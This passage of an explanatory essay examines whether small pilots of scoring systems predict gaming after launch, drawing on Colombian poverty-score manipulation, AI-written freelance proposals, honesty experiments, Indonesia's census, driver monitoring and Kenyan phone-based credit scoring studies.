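For example, suppose the old ranking satisfies 60% of searchers, both before and during the test, and the new one satisfies 66% in the test, so the measured effect is +6 points. If publishers then learn to game the new ranking and satisfaction falls to 58%, the true effect is −2 points and the bias is +8 points. If they instead produce better pages and satisfaction rises to 70%, the true effect is +10 points and the bias is −4 points.

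Zheng and Zhao focus mainly on the second case. They argue that small tests miss beneficial adaptation, because creators haven't yet adjusted their work and new items haven't had time to find an audience, so platforms reject or undervalue good changes. The launch results they report from the games platform Roblox are consistent with this. But the bias in the formula can be positive or negative, depending on whether adaptation helps or harms the new system, which the platform doesn't know when it runs the test. The bias also includes non-strategic effects, such as a new model having to learn from data that the old one shaped. The formula also accounts for the pilot share, ρ, but not for time. A system that went live for everyone yesterday has a pilot share of 100%, but nobody has adapted to it yet.

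### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia is a rare case in which people learned the formula of a scoring system that was already in use. In the early 1990s the government created a poverty score from 0 to 100, which a fixed formula calculated from a household's interview answers about housing, utilities, education, family and income. Urban families who scored 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government supplied the questionnaire and software, while municipalities carried out the interviews and processed the answers. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied about 18 million people in urban areas who were scored this way between 1994 and 2003.

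Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people had scores just below 47 than just above it. The table shows the estimated size of this drop at 47 in each year. None of the estimates up to 1997 is reliably different from zero.

| Year | Drop at a score of 47 | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
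| 1994 | 0.03 | Interviews begin; mayoral elections |
| 1995 | 0.08 | |
| 1996 | 0.08 | |
| 1997 | 0.02 | Officials receive the formula after July; mayoral elections |
| 1998 | 0.87 | |
| 1999 | 1.21 | Recession: the economy shrinks by 4.2% |
| 2000 | 1.42 | Mayoral elections |
| 2001 | 1.68 | |
| 2002 | 1.57 | |
| 2003 | 1.55 | More programmes use the score; mayoral elections |

A drop exactly at the threshold is suspicious but doesn't prove cheating, so Camacho and Conover looked for other signs. They recalculated the scores from the recorded answers and mostly got the same results, which means that few officials had simply typed in a lower score. But about 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality in the same month. Of these, 97% scored below the threshold, compared with half the people in a national survey from 1993, and 91%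 were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same schooling, earnings and possessions. This suggests that someone in the municipal office had found a combination of answers that worked and kept reusing it.

By a rough calculation, about three million people in a country of some 40 million had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That equals about a third of the number who should have qualified, and the changes cost about 7% of the health and social security budget.

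Several innocent explanations for the drop at 47 fail. If the recession had caused it, the drop should also appear in household surveys from 1997 and 2003, but it doesn't. The formula doesn't by itself produce more scores on one side of the threshold. The municipalities that carried out interviews did not become noticeably poorer over time, and the balance between poorer and richer neighbourhoods within municipalities stayed roughly constant. A gradual improvement in finding poor families would have moved the whole distribution down without creating a sharp drop at one score.

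It is harder to tell whether the Colombian case separates the effect of knowing the rule from the effect of the stakes. Until 2002 the score was mainly used for health insurance, so qualifying was probably worth about as much to a family in 1998 as in 1997. Municipalities had also been interviewing people since 1994, with full benefits at stake, and no drop had appeared. To that extent, the timing strongly favours knowledge of the rule as the explanation, and suggests that even years of large-scale use may reveal little adaptation while the rule stays obscure.

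But the stakes for mayors changed over the same period as the formula's release. In the early years, many people believed that an interview alone was enough to qualify, so local politicians could please voters by arranging more interviews before elections, and many did. As people realised that they needed a low score, lowering scores became a better way to win votes. Every municipality also received the formula at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without it.

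The election results suggest that stakes also mattered. Within municipalities, the drop at 47 was larger in the six months before an election when the previous contest had been closer, making an extra vote worth more to the mayor's party. Camacho and Conover found no such relationship six months earlier or in the previous year. The main estimates rest on only 132 observations, and mayors couldn't stand for immediate re-election, though they could help their party. Still, the most plausible reading is that the formula made this form of cheating possible and political rewards influenced how much occurred. The drop kept growing until 2001 without a second release of the formula. Officials may have needed time to learn the method from one another, or to lose their fear of getting caught.

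Families adapted too, by answering interviewers strategically. Bottia, Cardona-Sosa and Medina (2012) estimate that close to a fifth of those who received the subsidised insurance were ineligible and got it this way, and that better-off households gained most. For its second round of interviews, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the formula secret.

### When gaming becomes cheaper after the pilot

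Even a large, long pilot with full stakes measures only the gaming that people do with the tools available at the time. Generative AI has made some kinds of gaming almost effortless, as the market for freelance work shows. On Freelancer.com, clients post one-off jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. Tailoring a proposal to the job used to take effort, and better freelancers found that effort more worthwhile. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured how closely proposals for coding jobs fitted the job description. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring also predicted who would complete the job. After language models came into wide use, tailoring no longer predicted completion,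 and clients were willing to pay much less for it.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) followed 5.8 million applications on the same site over eight months of 2023. On 19 April, without notice, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a tailored letter. Using it raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. The correlation between tailoring and a private reply from the client fell by 52%, and the decline began in the first month. The correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, presumably because clients couldn't tell them from letters written with it.

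The jobs weren't noticeably different after 19 April, and clients posted about as many as before. An AI system that screened applicants partly on their letters could have passed a careful pilot in February, with real jobs and thousands of applicants, and lost much of its value by May. Some of the decline may be due to GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month before the button appeared, so the exact date matters less than it seems. The replies also show only how human clients treated the letters. The finding that letters stopped predicting completed jobs is more worrying for a designer of screening software.

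In the lending example, suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of finding the weak spot from $20 to $1 and the cost of using it from $2 to 20 cents. A lone borrower would then profit from gaming once approval is worth $4. If the lender repeated the $5 pilot that found no gaming, it would now find some, even though the stakes were the same and borrowers shared no information.

The amount of harm depends on what other information the decision-maker can use. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation of a market where proposals reveal nothing about ability, clients hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Other information the simulated clients could see, such as reputation on the site, was little help because it explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Real clients responded by giving more weight to track records, whose correlation with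 replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or the share of jobs completed in the five months after the button appeared, though they call this result preliminary.

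## The view that pilots are often right, or err the other way

The explanations based on stakes and scale both assume that people will game a system once they know how and can gain from it. But a lender who sees little gaming in a pilot may have honest customers, or a score that isn't worth gaming at any loan size. People may even adapt more during a pilot than after it, if they change their behaviour because they are in a trial and then go back to their old habits.

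### Honesty when lying pays

Economists often test honesty by asking participants to roll a die in private and report the number, with more money for higher reports. Researchers can't tell whether a particular person lied, but they know how often each number should come up, so they can estimate how much a group lied. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 participants in 47 countries. It put the results on a scale where 0 is what a truthful group would earn on average and 1 means that everyone claims the maximum. The average was 0.234, so participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a coin-toss game that pays only for heads, this would mean that 62 people in 100 claim heads instead of the expected 50, so about 12 of the 50 who threw tails would have lied.

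The hypothetical borrowers in earlier sections all game the score as soon as it is profitable. If only a quarter of real borrowers were willing to game it, the harm would level off well before the loans reached full size.

Larger rewards made little difference in these experiments, where the most a participant could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar was associated with a fall of 0.005 on the scale when Abeler and colleagues compared different studies, and a rise of 0.003 when they compared groups within the same study. The comparison within studies deserves more weight because the procedures were more alike, and it suggests that stakes may still matter. Over a range of $50, a rise of 0.003 per dollar would add 0.15 to the average of 0.234, although the true relationship may not be linear. People who reported repeatedly, up to 50 times, lied less than others.

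*Incentives and Cheating* (Kajackaite and Gneezy, 2017), which contributed 17 treatments and 1,303 people to the synthesis, found that larger rewards do increase lying when the lie cannot be exposed. In one version of the experiment, participants rolled a die and reported the result. In another, they thought of a number, rolled the die and said whether it matched. A hidden camera could have exposed a lie in the first version but not in the second, and larger rewards increased lying only in the second. So some people who appear honest whatever the reward may mainly fear exposure.

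This fear doesn't depend on a penalty. Abeler and colleagues ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people, and in one of them a computer made the random draw, so the researchers could check whether a report was true. Participants were anonymous and faced no financial penalty for lying, but they still exaggerated significantly less than when only the participant could know the true result. People also lied more when a lie was less conspicuous. When the researchers raised the proportion of winning draws from 10% to 60%, the share of losers who claimed to have won rose by almost 30 percentage points.

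This finding implies that a pilot could underestimate or overestimate lying after launch. A few hundred borrowers who have met the lender's staff may expect somebody to check their answers, while one applicant among a million may not. Lying would then increase after launch even if the loans stayed the same size. But a lender that introduces payslip checks at launch could see less lying than in its pilot.

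Another of the experiments changed what participants believed about other people's reports, so that one group expected claims of the high payoff to be over 20 percentage points more common than the other group did. That group did not lie more, which counts against the idea that people start gaming a system because they think everyone else does. The experiment doesn't show how knowledge of ways to game a system spreads, since everybody already knows how to lie about a coin toss.

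One objection to the laboratory evidence is that $50 is trivial beside a loan that could save a shop. This is partly right, because Kajackaite and Gneezy's results suggest that some people will lie if the reward is large enough, at least when nobody can catch them. A more serious problem is that a lender can't choose who applies. Abeler and colleagues excluded experiments in which people could decide whether to take part after learning the rules, but a score that is easy to fool will attract people who intend to fool it. Much gaming also involves no lie. Parents who fill an attic with unread books do own the books, so a reluctance to lie won't stop them. The laboratory evidence is therefore a reason to trust pilots of systems that ask people questions, provided the checks stay the same, but it is much less reason to trust pilots of systems that track behaviour.

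### Indonesia's census of the poor

A nationwide experiment in Indonesia tested adaptation at a scale that few pilots reach. Every three or four years the government sends interviewers to poorer households to ask about their housing and possessions, then uses a secret formula to decide who receives benefits based on the answers. The 2015 round covered 25 million households with 92 million members. For *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests* (2020), Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues worked with the government to vary two of the questions at random across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either active SIM cards or the type of toilet.

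Households had good reason to think these answers mattered. Officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would determine benefits. They had also kept 26 of the 29 questions about possessions from the previous census, so a family asked about its television could expect the same question next time. The final formula ignored the new questions, but only a small group of officials knew that.

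About six months later, a separate government survey of some 290,000 households covered all four items. In provinces where the census had included the television question, reported ownership was 1.7 percentage points lower, a fall of about 15%, since only 11% of households owned one. This is striking because the survey had no influence on benefits and only about 40% of households had been in the census. The other three questions had no detectable effect. After another year, the difference in reported televisions had disappeared.

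Families kept buying televisions. Banerjee and colleagues obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm, covering 85–90% of the large flat-screen market. Sales in the affected provinces would have had to drop by 61% to explain the fall in reported ownership. The estimated change was a small increase, and the data rule out a drop of more than about 4%. At least 96% of the fall in reported ownership therefore came from changes in what people told interviewers. Telephone company records also showed no clear change in SIM cards, though those estimates are less precise.

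The pattern makes sense given the effort or sacrifice each kind of manipulation requires. Hiding a television under a cloth takes a minute, whereas going without one until the next census means years of missed programmes. Rooms and toilets are hard to hide from an interviewer who walks through the house. Owners also had the most to gain from denying a television. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that if the formula had counted the new items, doing so would have raised many owners' chances of benefits by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items.

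The 15% figure could be far too low for a system that relies on what applicants say. It comes from a later survey in which people had nothing to gain from lying, so it doesn't show how much they lied in the census itself, where benefits were at stake. The sales data don't have this problem because they record real purchases. Those purchases hardly changed, although the census covered a third of the population and a family that fully understood the system would have faced the equivalent of a 15% tax on its spending.

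The secrecy of the formula limits how far this result generalizes. The census asked about 34 features of a household's home and possessions, and no family could work out how much giving up a television would help them. When England and Scotland taxed windows in the 18th and 19th centuries, the rule was simple and public, and owners boarded up their windows. In Colombia, too, manipulation of the poverty score rose sharply only after officials had the formula. The Indonesian result is therefore good evidence that adaptation can stay small at very large scale while the rule is obscure and the scored behaviour is expensive to change. As long as its formula stayed secret, a lender that scored real purchases could reasonably trust a pilot that found little gaming.

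### Drivers on their best behaviour

People may behave better than usual when they know they are being watched, which researchers call an observation or Hawthorne effect. In a pilot, this can make a system look more effective than it will be later. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a case in which the watching stopped. An American car insurer offered new customers a device that recorded their driving for up to six months. Those who accepted got a small discount immediately and, if they drove well, lower premiums from then on. They knew that the insurer disliked high mileage, night driving, speeding and harsh braking, but not exactly how it calculated the discount. The device could beep when it recorded something that counted against them.

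Jin and Vasserman had records of more than a million drivers from 2012 to 2016. They compared each monitored driver's insurance claims during and after monitoring, using the change among unmonitored drivers over the same periods to control for other trends. Claims were 23% lower during monitoring than afterwards. Monitoring lasted 142 days on average, and the estimated reduction for a full six months is about 30%. Claims in the two groups moved in parallel in the following periods, so monitoring, rather than a longer trend, seems to explain the change.

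The insurer offered this as a regular programme, but the monitored months resemble a pilot. If the insurer had used those months to forecast the same customers' later claims, its forecast would have been far too low. The drivers had really become safer, so they weren't gaming the programme, but the improvement didn't last.

The driving scores were still useful. A driver whose score was one standard deviation worse than average had 29% more claims in the first six months after monitoring. Jin and Vasserman also found no systematic difference in how much different kinds of drivers improved. This resembles the case where every applicant adds ten points to her score. The trial misstated the level of risk but ranked drivers fairly well, and an insurer can correct the level once it has data from some unmonitored months.

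An obvious objection is that the insurer paid these drivers to drive safely. Jin and Vasserman acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the discount. The drivers had also volunteered, and only 10–20% of new customers completed the monitoring, so the rest might have changed their driving less.

A randomised trial helps separate the two effects. Ebert, McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving*, recruited 1,449 American drivers and recorded their driving with a phone app for 24 weeks. After a six-week baseline, a control group kept using the app but got no feedback or reward for safe driving. Three other groups received weekly feedback for 12 weeks and could earn up to $100. Compared with the control group, these groups reduced speeding by 11–13%, hard braking by 16–21%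 and rapid acceleration by 16–25%.

The control group's average safety score was 76.2 at baseline, during the 12 weeks and in the six weeks afterwards. If people drove carefully at first because of the app and then forgot about it, this score should have fallen. The trial can't rule out a lasting observation effect, because the app was recording from the first day. Drivers' own impressions don't help much either, since 53% of the control-group drivers who answered the exit survey agreed that the programme had made them safer drivers.

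The reply therefore succeeds to the extent that rewards and feedback change driving beyond any effect of being watched. But it doesn't show that pilots understate adaptation, because many pilots also include a payment, extra attention or a temporary incentive. The insurer's monitoring may even have created a stronger incentive because it was short. If careful driving earns a 7% discount, the average in Jin and Vasserman's data, on a premium of $380 every six months, a driver who stays for three more years saves about $160 for six careful months. With permanent monitoring, the same six months might save her only $27, because she would have to earn the discount again every six months. Lucas's temporary tax credit had a similar effect.

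It is less clear whether people keep driving better after the rewards end. In Ebert and colleagues' trial, the treated groups' overall safety scores had not fallen six weeks after the rewards ended, though some of the gains on individual behaviours were no longer statistically reliable. Among the insurer's customers, claims went up once monitoring stopped. One difference is that Ebert's drivers still had the app on their phones. Both results could be explained if people need some reward to start driving better but continue only while somebody is watching. However, the studies also measured different things, with driving scores used in Ebert's trial and insurance claims in the other study.

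Larger payments don't always produce more adaptation. Delgado, Ebert and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback and Financial Incentives for Reducing Cell Phone Use While Driving*, ran a seven-week trial with 2,020 insurance customers. Combinations of feedback and money cut handheld phone use by 15–21%, but doubling the maximum reward from $50 to $100 didn't reduce it further. In Ebert and colleagues' later trial, phone use didn't improve. According to Penn Medicine's *Safe driving habits boosted by insurance plans* (2026), the researchers suspect that the app's scoring was too generous, because the average driver handled a phone 6% of the time and still effectively got an "A" for phone use. Drivers seem to have worked on the behaviours they scored poorly on, so a badly set score can hide people's capacity to adapt.

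Pilots may also encourage experimentation, because mistakes have no consequences. A borrower in a trial can submit three versions of her application to see which one the system prefers. After launch, a rejected application might go on her credit record, which makes each attempt riskier. Some of the interest in a new system also comes from its novelty and will fade. A pilot could therefore overestimate adaptation by revealing tricks that few people would look for later. Those tricks are still useful for a designer to know about, provided she doesn't assume that everyone will use them.

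### Predictions for a staged rollout

If honesty and the fear of exposure limit gaming, a lender that raises its loans from $5 to $200 should see only a modest increase in false answers, as long as it checks them the same way. Changing how it checks answers should have a larger effect than changing the loan size. The lender could test this by keeping loans at $50 and telling half the applicants, truthfully, that it will verify their answers.

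Where the rule is obscure, people should change easily falsified answers as soon as they think those answers matter, even in a fairly small trial with real loans. Behaviour that is hard to change should stay much the same at every stage. Adaptation driven by novelty and experimentation should surge when each group first encounters the system, then decline even as the number of users grows. In some settings people may comply more as enforcement spreads, as some Facebook users did under automated moderation. The stakes and scale explanations predict that gaming will increase, so a steady increase from stage to stage, with the same checks throughout, would be strong evidence against this view.

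Worse results after launch are harder to interpret, because they can also occur when participants stop being on their best behaviour. If an insurer sees claims rise after a trial, drivers may have learned to fool the score, or they may only have gone back to their old habits. Records from before the trial would help distinguish these explanations. If drivers have gone back to old habits, their claims should return to roughly the earlier level and stay there. If they have learned to fool the score, their scores should keep improving while their claims do not.

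## Credit scoring: do people respond in proportion to what they can gain?

The best evidence on this question comes from two Kenyan studies with different weaknesses. In the loan questionnaire described earlier, one group had a real loan at stake and the other had nothing at stake, but the groups weren't randomly assigned. In a later experiment, researchers paid smartphone users randomly chosen amounts to change how they used their phones, but didn't lend them money.

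### What the Gini coefficient measures

A lender uses a score mainly to rank applicants by risk, and the Gini coefficient measures how good that ranking is. It is based on every possible pair of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid. The coefficient is the number of pairs in which the score rated the defaulter as riskier, minus the number in which it rated the repayer as riskier, divided by the total number of pairs. If two out of five borrowers default, there are six pairs. A score that gets five of them right and one wrong has a Gini coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or 67%.

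The coefficient depends only on the order of applicants, so it stays the same if everybody exaggerates equally. If a score ranks applicants badly, some must have exaggerated more than others, or so many must have reached the top of the scale that the score no longer separates them, or the answers must relate to repayment differently in this group.

### The questionnaire tested in both directions

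*A Human Resources Approach to Entrepreneurship* (Dlugosch, 2016) reports a test that Dlugosch ran with Klinger, Frese and Klehe. They took 342 people from each group, 167 of whom had defaulted. They built one model on 80% of each set, then tested each model on the remaining 20% of both sets.

| Model built on the answers of | Gini coefficient among existing borrowers | Gini coefficient among applicants |
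|---|---|---|
| Existing borrowers | 35.0% | 1.8% |
| Applicants | 5.9% | 20.9% |

The model built on existing borrowers ranked about 67% of pairs of existing borrowers correctly, but only 51% of pairs of applicants. The model built on applicants did little better than chance on existing borrowers. It should have worked reasonably well on them if applicants' answers were just a noisier version of the same information. Answers that predicted repayment in one group apparently didn't predict it in the other.

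Conscientiousness scores averaged 19.5 among existing borrowers and 24.6 among applicants, a difference of about 1.35 times the standard deviation among existing borrowers. The difference was 1.6 standard deviations for integrity and only 0.4 for openness to experience.

In the 16-country follow-up, the shape of the distribution differed too. The integrity and conscientiousness scores of 1,715 people with nothing at stake were spread almost symmetrically around the average, while those of 35,774 applicants bunched towards the top, with a tail of low scorers. Such a change in shape doesn't necessarily mean that people's order changed, though Dlugosch argues that it implies a considerable change. If low scorers exaggerated most, but never by enough to overtake anyone, the scores would bunch at the top and the order would stay the same. The evidence that the ranking changed therefore has to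 come from the smaller test in both directions.

### Why the questionnaire result is less certain than it looks

Each held-back sample contained about 68 people, of whom about 33 had defaulted. By a standard approximation, that gives every coefficient in the table a margin of error of more than 25 points either way. If the first model really ranked both groups equally well, a gap as large as that between 35.0% and 1.8% would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The coefficients fell in both directions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the sizes of the falls are very uncertain.

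The two groups also had different businesses. A third of the existing borrowers had revenues below $1,000, compared with a tenth of the applicants, and 62% of the borrowers were in commerce, compared with 88% of the applicants. The researchers didn't adjust for these differences when they tested the models, and a model built on microfinance customers might fail on larger traders even if everybody answered honestly. To rule this out, they would have needed some customers of the applicants' banks to answer with nothing at stake.

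Two features of the data may have exaggerated the contrast. Existing borrowers answered at least six months after receiving their loans, so some may already have fallen behind, and people in arrears may answer questions about planning or honesty differently. That would make the answers look better at predicting default than they were. Applicants answered before borrowing, but the banks used the test score to decide whom to approve, and only approved applicants could default. The least promising applicants were probably missing, which makes the rest harder to rank.

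The data came from EFL Global, a company that uses such tests to score loan applicants. Contracts prevented Dlugosch from disclosing the exact questions or how the score weighted them, which makes the result hard to repeat. But the company had no obvious reason to want this result, since it means that lenders can't adopt a test based only on research with volunteers. Dlugosch calls this a "chicken and egg" problem, because banks are reluctant to use an unproven test on real applicants, but the test can't be proven without them.

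Even without these flaws, the questionnaire would not show how behaviour changes as the reward grows, because it only compares no loan with a loan. A pilot with $5 loans would have revealed most of the change if people start making their answers look better as soon as any money is involved, as the laboratory studies of lying would suggest, but almost none of it if they start only when the loan could keep a shop open.

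### Random rewards for using a phone differently

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) designed an app that recorded how people in Nairobi used their phones, to measure how they responded to several levels of reward. Their paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, is the full version of the work behind the gradual model of gaming, in which each person changes her behaviour by the reward per unit divided by the manipulation cost. EconPapers lists it in the *American Economic Review* for 2026. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app imitated a digital lender by paying people according to their recorded behaviour. The average weekly payment was close to the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, about $4.80.

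The 1,557 participants received a new offer each Wednesday and had until the following Tuesday to respond. They had to accept each offer before seeing it, so an unattractive one couldn't put them off taking part. In some weeks they received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In other weeks the app offered a stated amount for one kind of action, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 cents) for every incoming call.

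The researchers drew the amount at random from six multiples of a base rate: -2, -1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the amount was negative, each action reduced the payment. They set the base rate separately for each behaviour, so that somebody in the top tenth of normal use would earn the maximum at the highest multiple without doing anything extra. That maximum was 250 shillings at first and 1,000, or about $10, from late October 2019.

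In the online appendix of August 2026, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) combine the results for all behaviours that had both positive and negative rewards. People's responses rose roughly linearly with the reward. They responded less to penalties, though few participants received any. This pattern does not resemble the hypothetical in which no borrowers game the score at $50 and all of them do at $100.

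The average response could follow a straight line even if many individuals made all-or-nothing decisions. The plotted curve was also smoothed heavily enough to flatten a modest step. And the cap on payments made it harder to find a sharper response at the top, since heavy users had nothing more to gain once they reached the maximum. Still, the average response matters most to a lender with thousands of borrowers, and it was close to proportional within this range of rewards.

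### Some behaviour costs almost nothing to change

People changed some behaviours far more than others. The table gives the estimated manipulation cost of several behaviours and, using the gradual model, how many extra actions a week an average person would take for a reward of one cent each. Costs are in cents per action squared, so dividing the reward per action by the cost gives a number of actions.

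| Behaviour | Manipulation cost | Extra actions a week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text you | 6.04 | 0.2 |

These differences make sense because sending a text takes little effort and usually brings a reply, while getting more people to text you takes their cooperation. The average length of calls was far harder still to change, since that means changing many calls. Lengthening the average evening call by a second had an estimated cost of almost 20,000, compared with 0.48 for making an extra call.

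The individual estimates are less precise than they look in the table. In a simple comparison that doesn't use the gradual model, a reward of one cent per text raised the number sent by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. Björkegren and colleagues can firmly reject the hypothesis that rewards affected none of the behaviours, but the ratio between the responses of two behaviours could be quite different from the one in the table.

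People also differed in gaming ability. Someone at the 90th percentile found it about twice as easy to change a given behaviour as someone at the 10th. Participants who described their technical skills as advanced found it only 9% easier than others, so a lender that knew who they were would still miss most of the variation. The differences between people were widest for the behaviours that were easiest to change on average. This is a problem for a lender because gaming distorts a ranking when some people do it more than others.

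A survey suggests that asking people which behaviours are easy to fake would be a poor substitute for running the experiment, because respondents had some idea of which were easier but very little idea of how much easier. The researchers asked 13 experts in fields such as development economics and machine learning, along with 158 online workers, and paid them for accurate predictions. Across behaviours, the costs implied by their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in Kenya. For the seven behaviours used in the rules for predicting income and intelligence, the highest cost was about one and a half times the lowest in the survey, compared with about a hundred times in the experiment.

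Björkegren and colleagues used the survey's rough guesses of the costs to design a rule for predicting income, then simulated how people would respond to it. The rule achieved about 80% of the improvement expected from one based on the measured costs. For predicting intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement. A survey may therefore be worth its small price, but a lender wouldn't know in advance whether it would help.

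### A rule that allows for gaming

Björkegren and colleagues measured these costs to build what they call a strategy-robust rule. They predict how people will behave once the rule is in force, and set its weights for that behaviour rather than for what people did beforehand.

For a single behaviour, write *x* for what a person naturally does and *y* for the payment she ought to receive. In a lender's case, *y* might be the right size of loan. The rule pays α + β times her observed behaviour. An ordinary regression chooses α and β to minimise the average of

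(*y* − α − β*x*)²,

which assumes that she will carry on as before. The robust rule instead minimises the average of

(*y* − α − β(*x* + γβ/*c*))²,

where *c* is the average cost of changing the behaviour and γ is her gaming ability, with 1 for a typical person. The added term, γβ/*c*, is the amount by which she will change what she does. The weight β now appears twice, because it determines both how much the behaviour counts and how far people will go to change it.

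To estimate the rule, the researchers first averaged each person's behaviour over the weeks without incentives to find *x*. They then used the random rewards to estimate *c* for each behaviour, and the differences between people facing similar rewards to estimate a distribution for γ. Finally, they used a computer to search for the weights with the lowest error, repeatedly drawing values of γ from that distribution because a lender wouldn't know how good a particular applicant was at gaming. The data on what people deserved came only from the training stage.

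The constant α can correct for a response that is the same for everyone, but not for differences in people's ability to game the score. When the weight β doubles, people change their behaviour twice as much and each change counts twice as much, so the unwanted differences in their scores quadruple. The robust rule therefore usually puts less weight on behaviour that is easy to change. It doesn't drop such behaviour automatically, because a lender would then lose useful information. In Nairobi, some of the most predictive measures, such as average battery level, were also easy to manipulate.

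The standard rule for guessing income, a form of regression that discards weak predictors, added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent and added 0.065 cents for each text received. At the estimated cost, the deduction alone should lead the average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule kept nearly the same weight on calls but cut the deduction for each text sent to 0.107 cents. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are somewhat harder to change.

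In simulations based on the Kenyan costs, a rule repeatedly retrained on fresh data performed almost as well as the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was slight for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule eventually performed worse than the original had before any retraining. A lender that stopped checking after the fourth round would have judged retraining too favourably.

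### Hidden and disclosed rules

In the last stage of the experiment, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they were, for instance, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied which rule made the guess and what participants knew about it. Some knew only which trait the app was looking for and the maximum payment. Others also saw the formula and could move sliders to see how each behaviour would affect their earnings.

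The next table gives the typical error, which is the gap in dollars between what people received under the rule and what they should have received given their actual characteristics. It combines all the characteristics the rules tried to predict.

| Rule | Hidden from participants | Disclosed to participants |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. If a lender had disclosed its rule and also switched to the robust version, error would have been only 9% higher than with the hidden standard rule. The robust rule was reliably better, by about 51 cents, once people knew the formula. Its 7-cent advantage with the formula hidden could easily be due to chance. The result for income alone was in the same direction but too imprecise to be strong evidence.

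People who didn't know the formula were poor at guessing it. Only 38% of the estimated effects on their behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75% when people had seen it. When asked to look like high earners without seeing the formula, people made slightly fewer calls and sent slightly more texts on average, the opposite of what it rewarded, though these changes could have been due to chance. The same prize had very different effects depending on what people knew, which helps to reconcile the experiment with the questionnaire, where applicants could easily guess which answers a bank would like.

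Three features of the study are reasons to treat the 23% with caution. The researchers chose the characteristics partly because the standard and robust rules for them differed noticeably. This favours cases where gaming matters, so an ordinary score might lose less from disclosure. Phone use was also a weak predictor of income to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation. The rules used in the field differed slightly from the final ones, partly because of a coding error, though the typical robust rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected from the final version.

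A check in the appendix raises a more serious doubt about whether disclosure does harm. Participants who had earlier been rewarded for one of the behaviours in a rule might have learned something from it, so Björkegren and colleagues repeated the comparison without them. The robust rule still had the lower error when both rules were disclosed, at $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule's error was now higher when the rule was hidden, at $5.12, than when it was disclosed. The $5.12 figure is very imprecise, and the reversal may be noise. Still, the evidence for the robust rule's advantage is stronger than the evidence that disclosure does harm.

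### Can a lender extrapolate from small rewards?

With a near-linear response, a lender should be able to extrapolate from modest rewards. The researchers did something close to this when they measured the response to rewards for single behaviours and used it to predict what would happen when a whole rule was disclosed.

The prediction was very close for the robust rule, with an expected error of $4.02 and an actual error of $4.13. For the standard rule, the expected error was $7.78 and the actual error was $4.64. The error did rise, but by only about a fifth of the predicted amount, so extrapolating from small rewards greatly overstated the damage to this more vulnerable rule. The method was better at identifying which rules would be damaged most than at predicting the size of the damage. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that this may be enough, because a designer mainly needs to avoid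 rules that are easy to exploit.

People's responses can't keep growing in proportion to the reward. At one cent a text, the estimated effect is 29 extra texts a week. A proportional response to a dollar a text would be nearly 2,900 a week, or more than 400 a day. People would run out of time, or they would find software to send the texts with almost no effort. The largest prize in the experiment was about $10, so a lender planning $200 loans would be extrapolating far beyond what the researchers observed. A cash reward is also worth its full value to honest people, while a loan is not, because they would repay it.

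The larger gap in the evidence is about whether bigger rewards lead people to find out what a system rewards. When the app offered 12 shillings for each incoming call, participants knew exactly what to do, so they faced no fixed cost of searching for a weak spot, which is what creates the threshold in the earlier lending example. When the formula was hidden and searching could have earned them more, the top prize was always about the same. The experiment therefore shows a smooth response to a known rule and a confused response to a hidden one, but it can't show whether a much larger prize would have led anybody to work the hidden rule out.

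Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report on a man who spent several months studying a digital lender's approvals. He used 30 SIM cards to generate data until he understood the pattern, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared. He would have needed to do this work however much there was to steal. A pilot offering 500 people $5 loans would have had only $2,500 to steal, too little to justify months of work. Its organisers would have seen no response at all, so they could not have detected the danger by scaling up a slight one.

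How informative a small-reward pilot is depends on which of these two kinds of gaming a lender has more reason to fear. If borrowers can see or guess what the score rewards, and can change it a little at a time, the pilot should reveal the gaming and may even exaggerate it. If borrowers must first put effort into working out the rule, a pilot that finds little gaming offers little reassurance. Disclosing the rule to some participants removes the need for that effort, so it can expose a weakness that a small increase in the reward would not.

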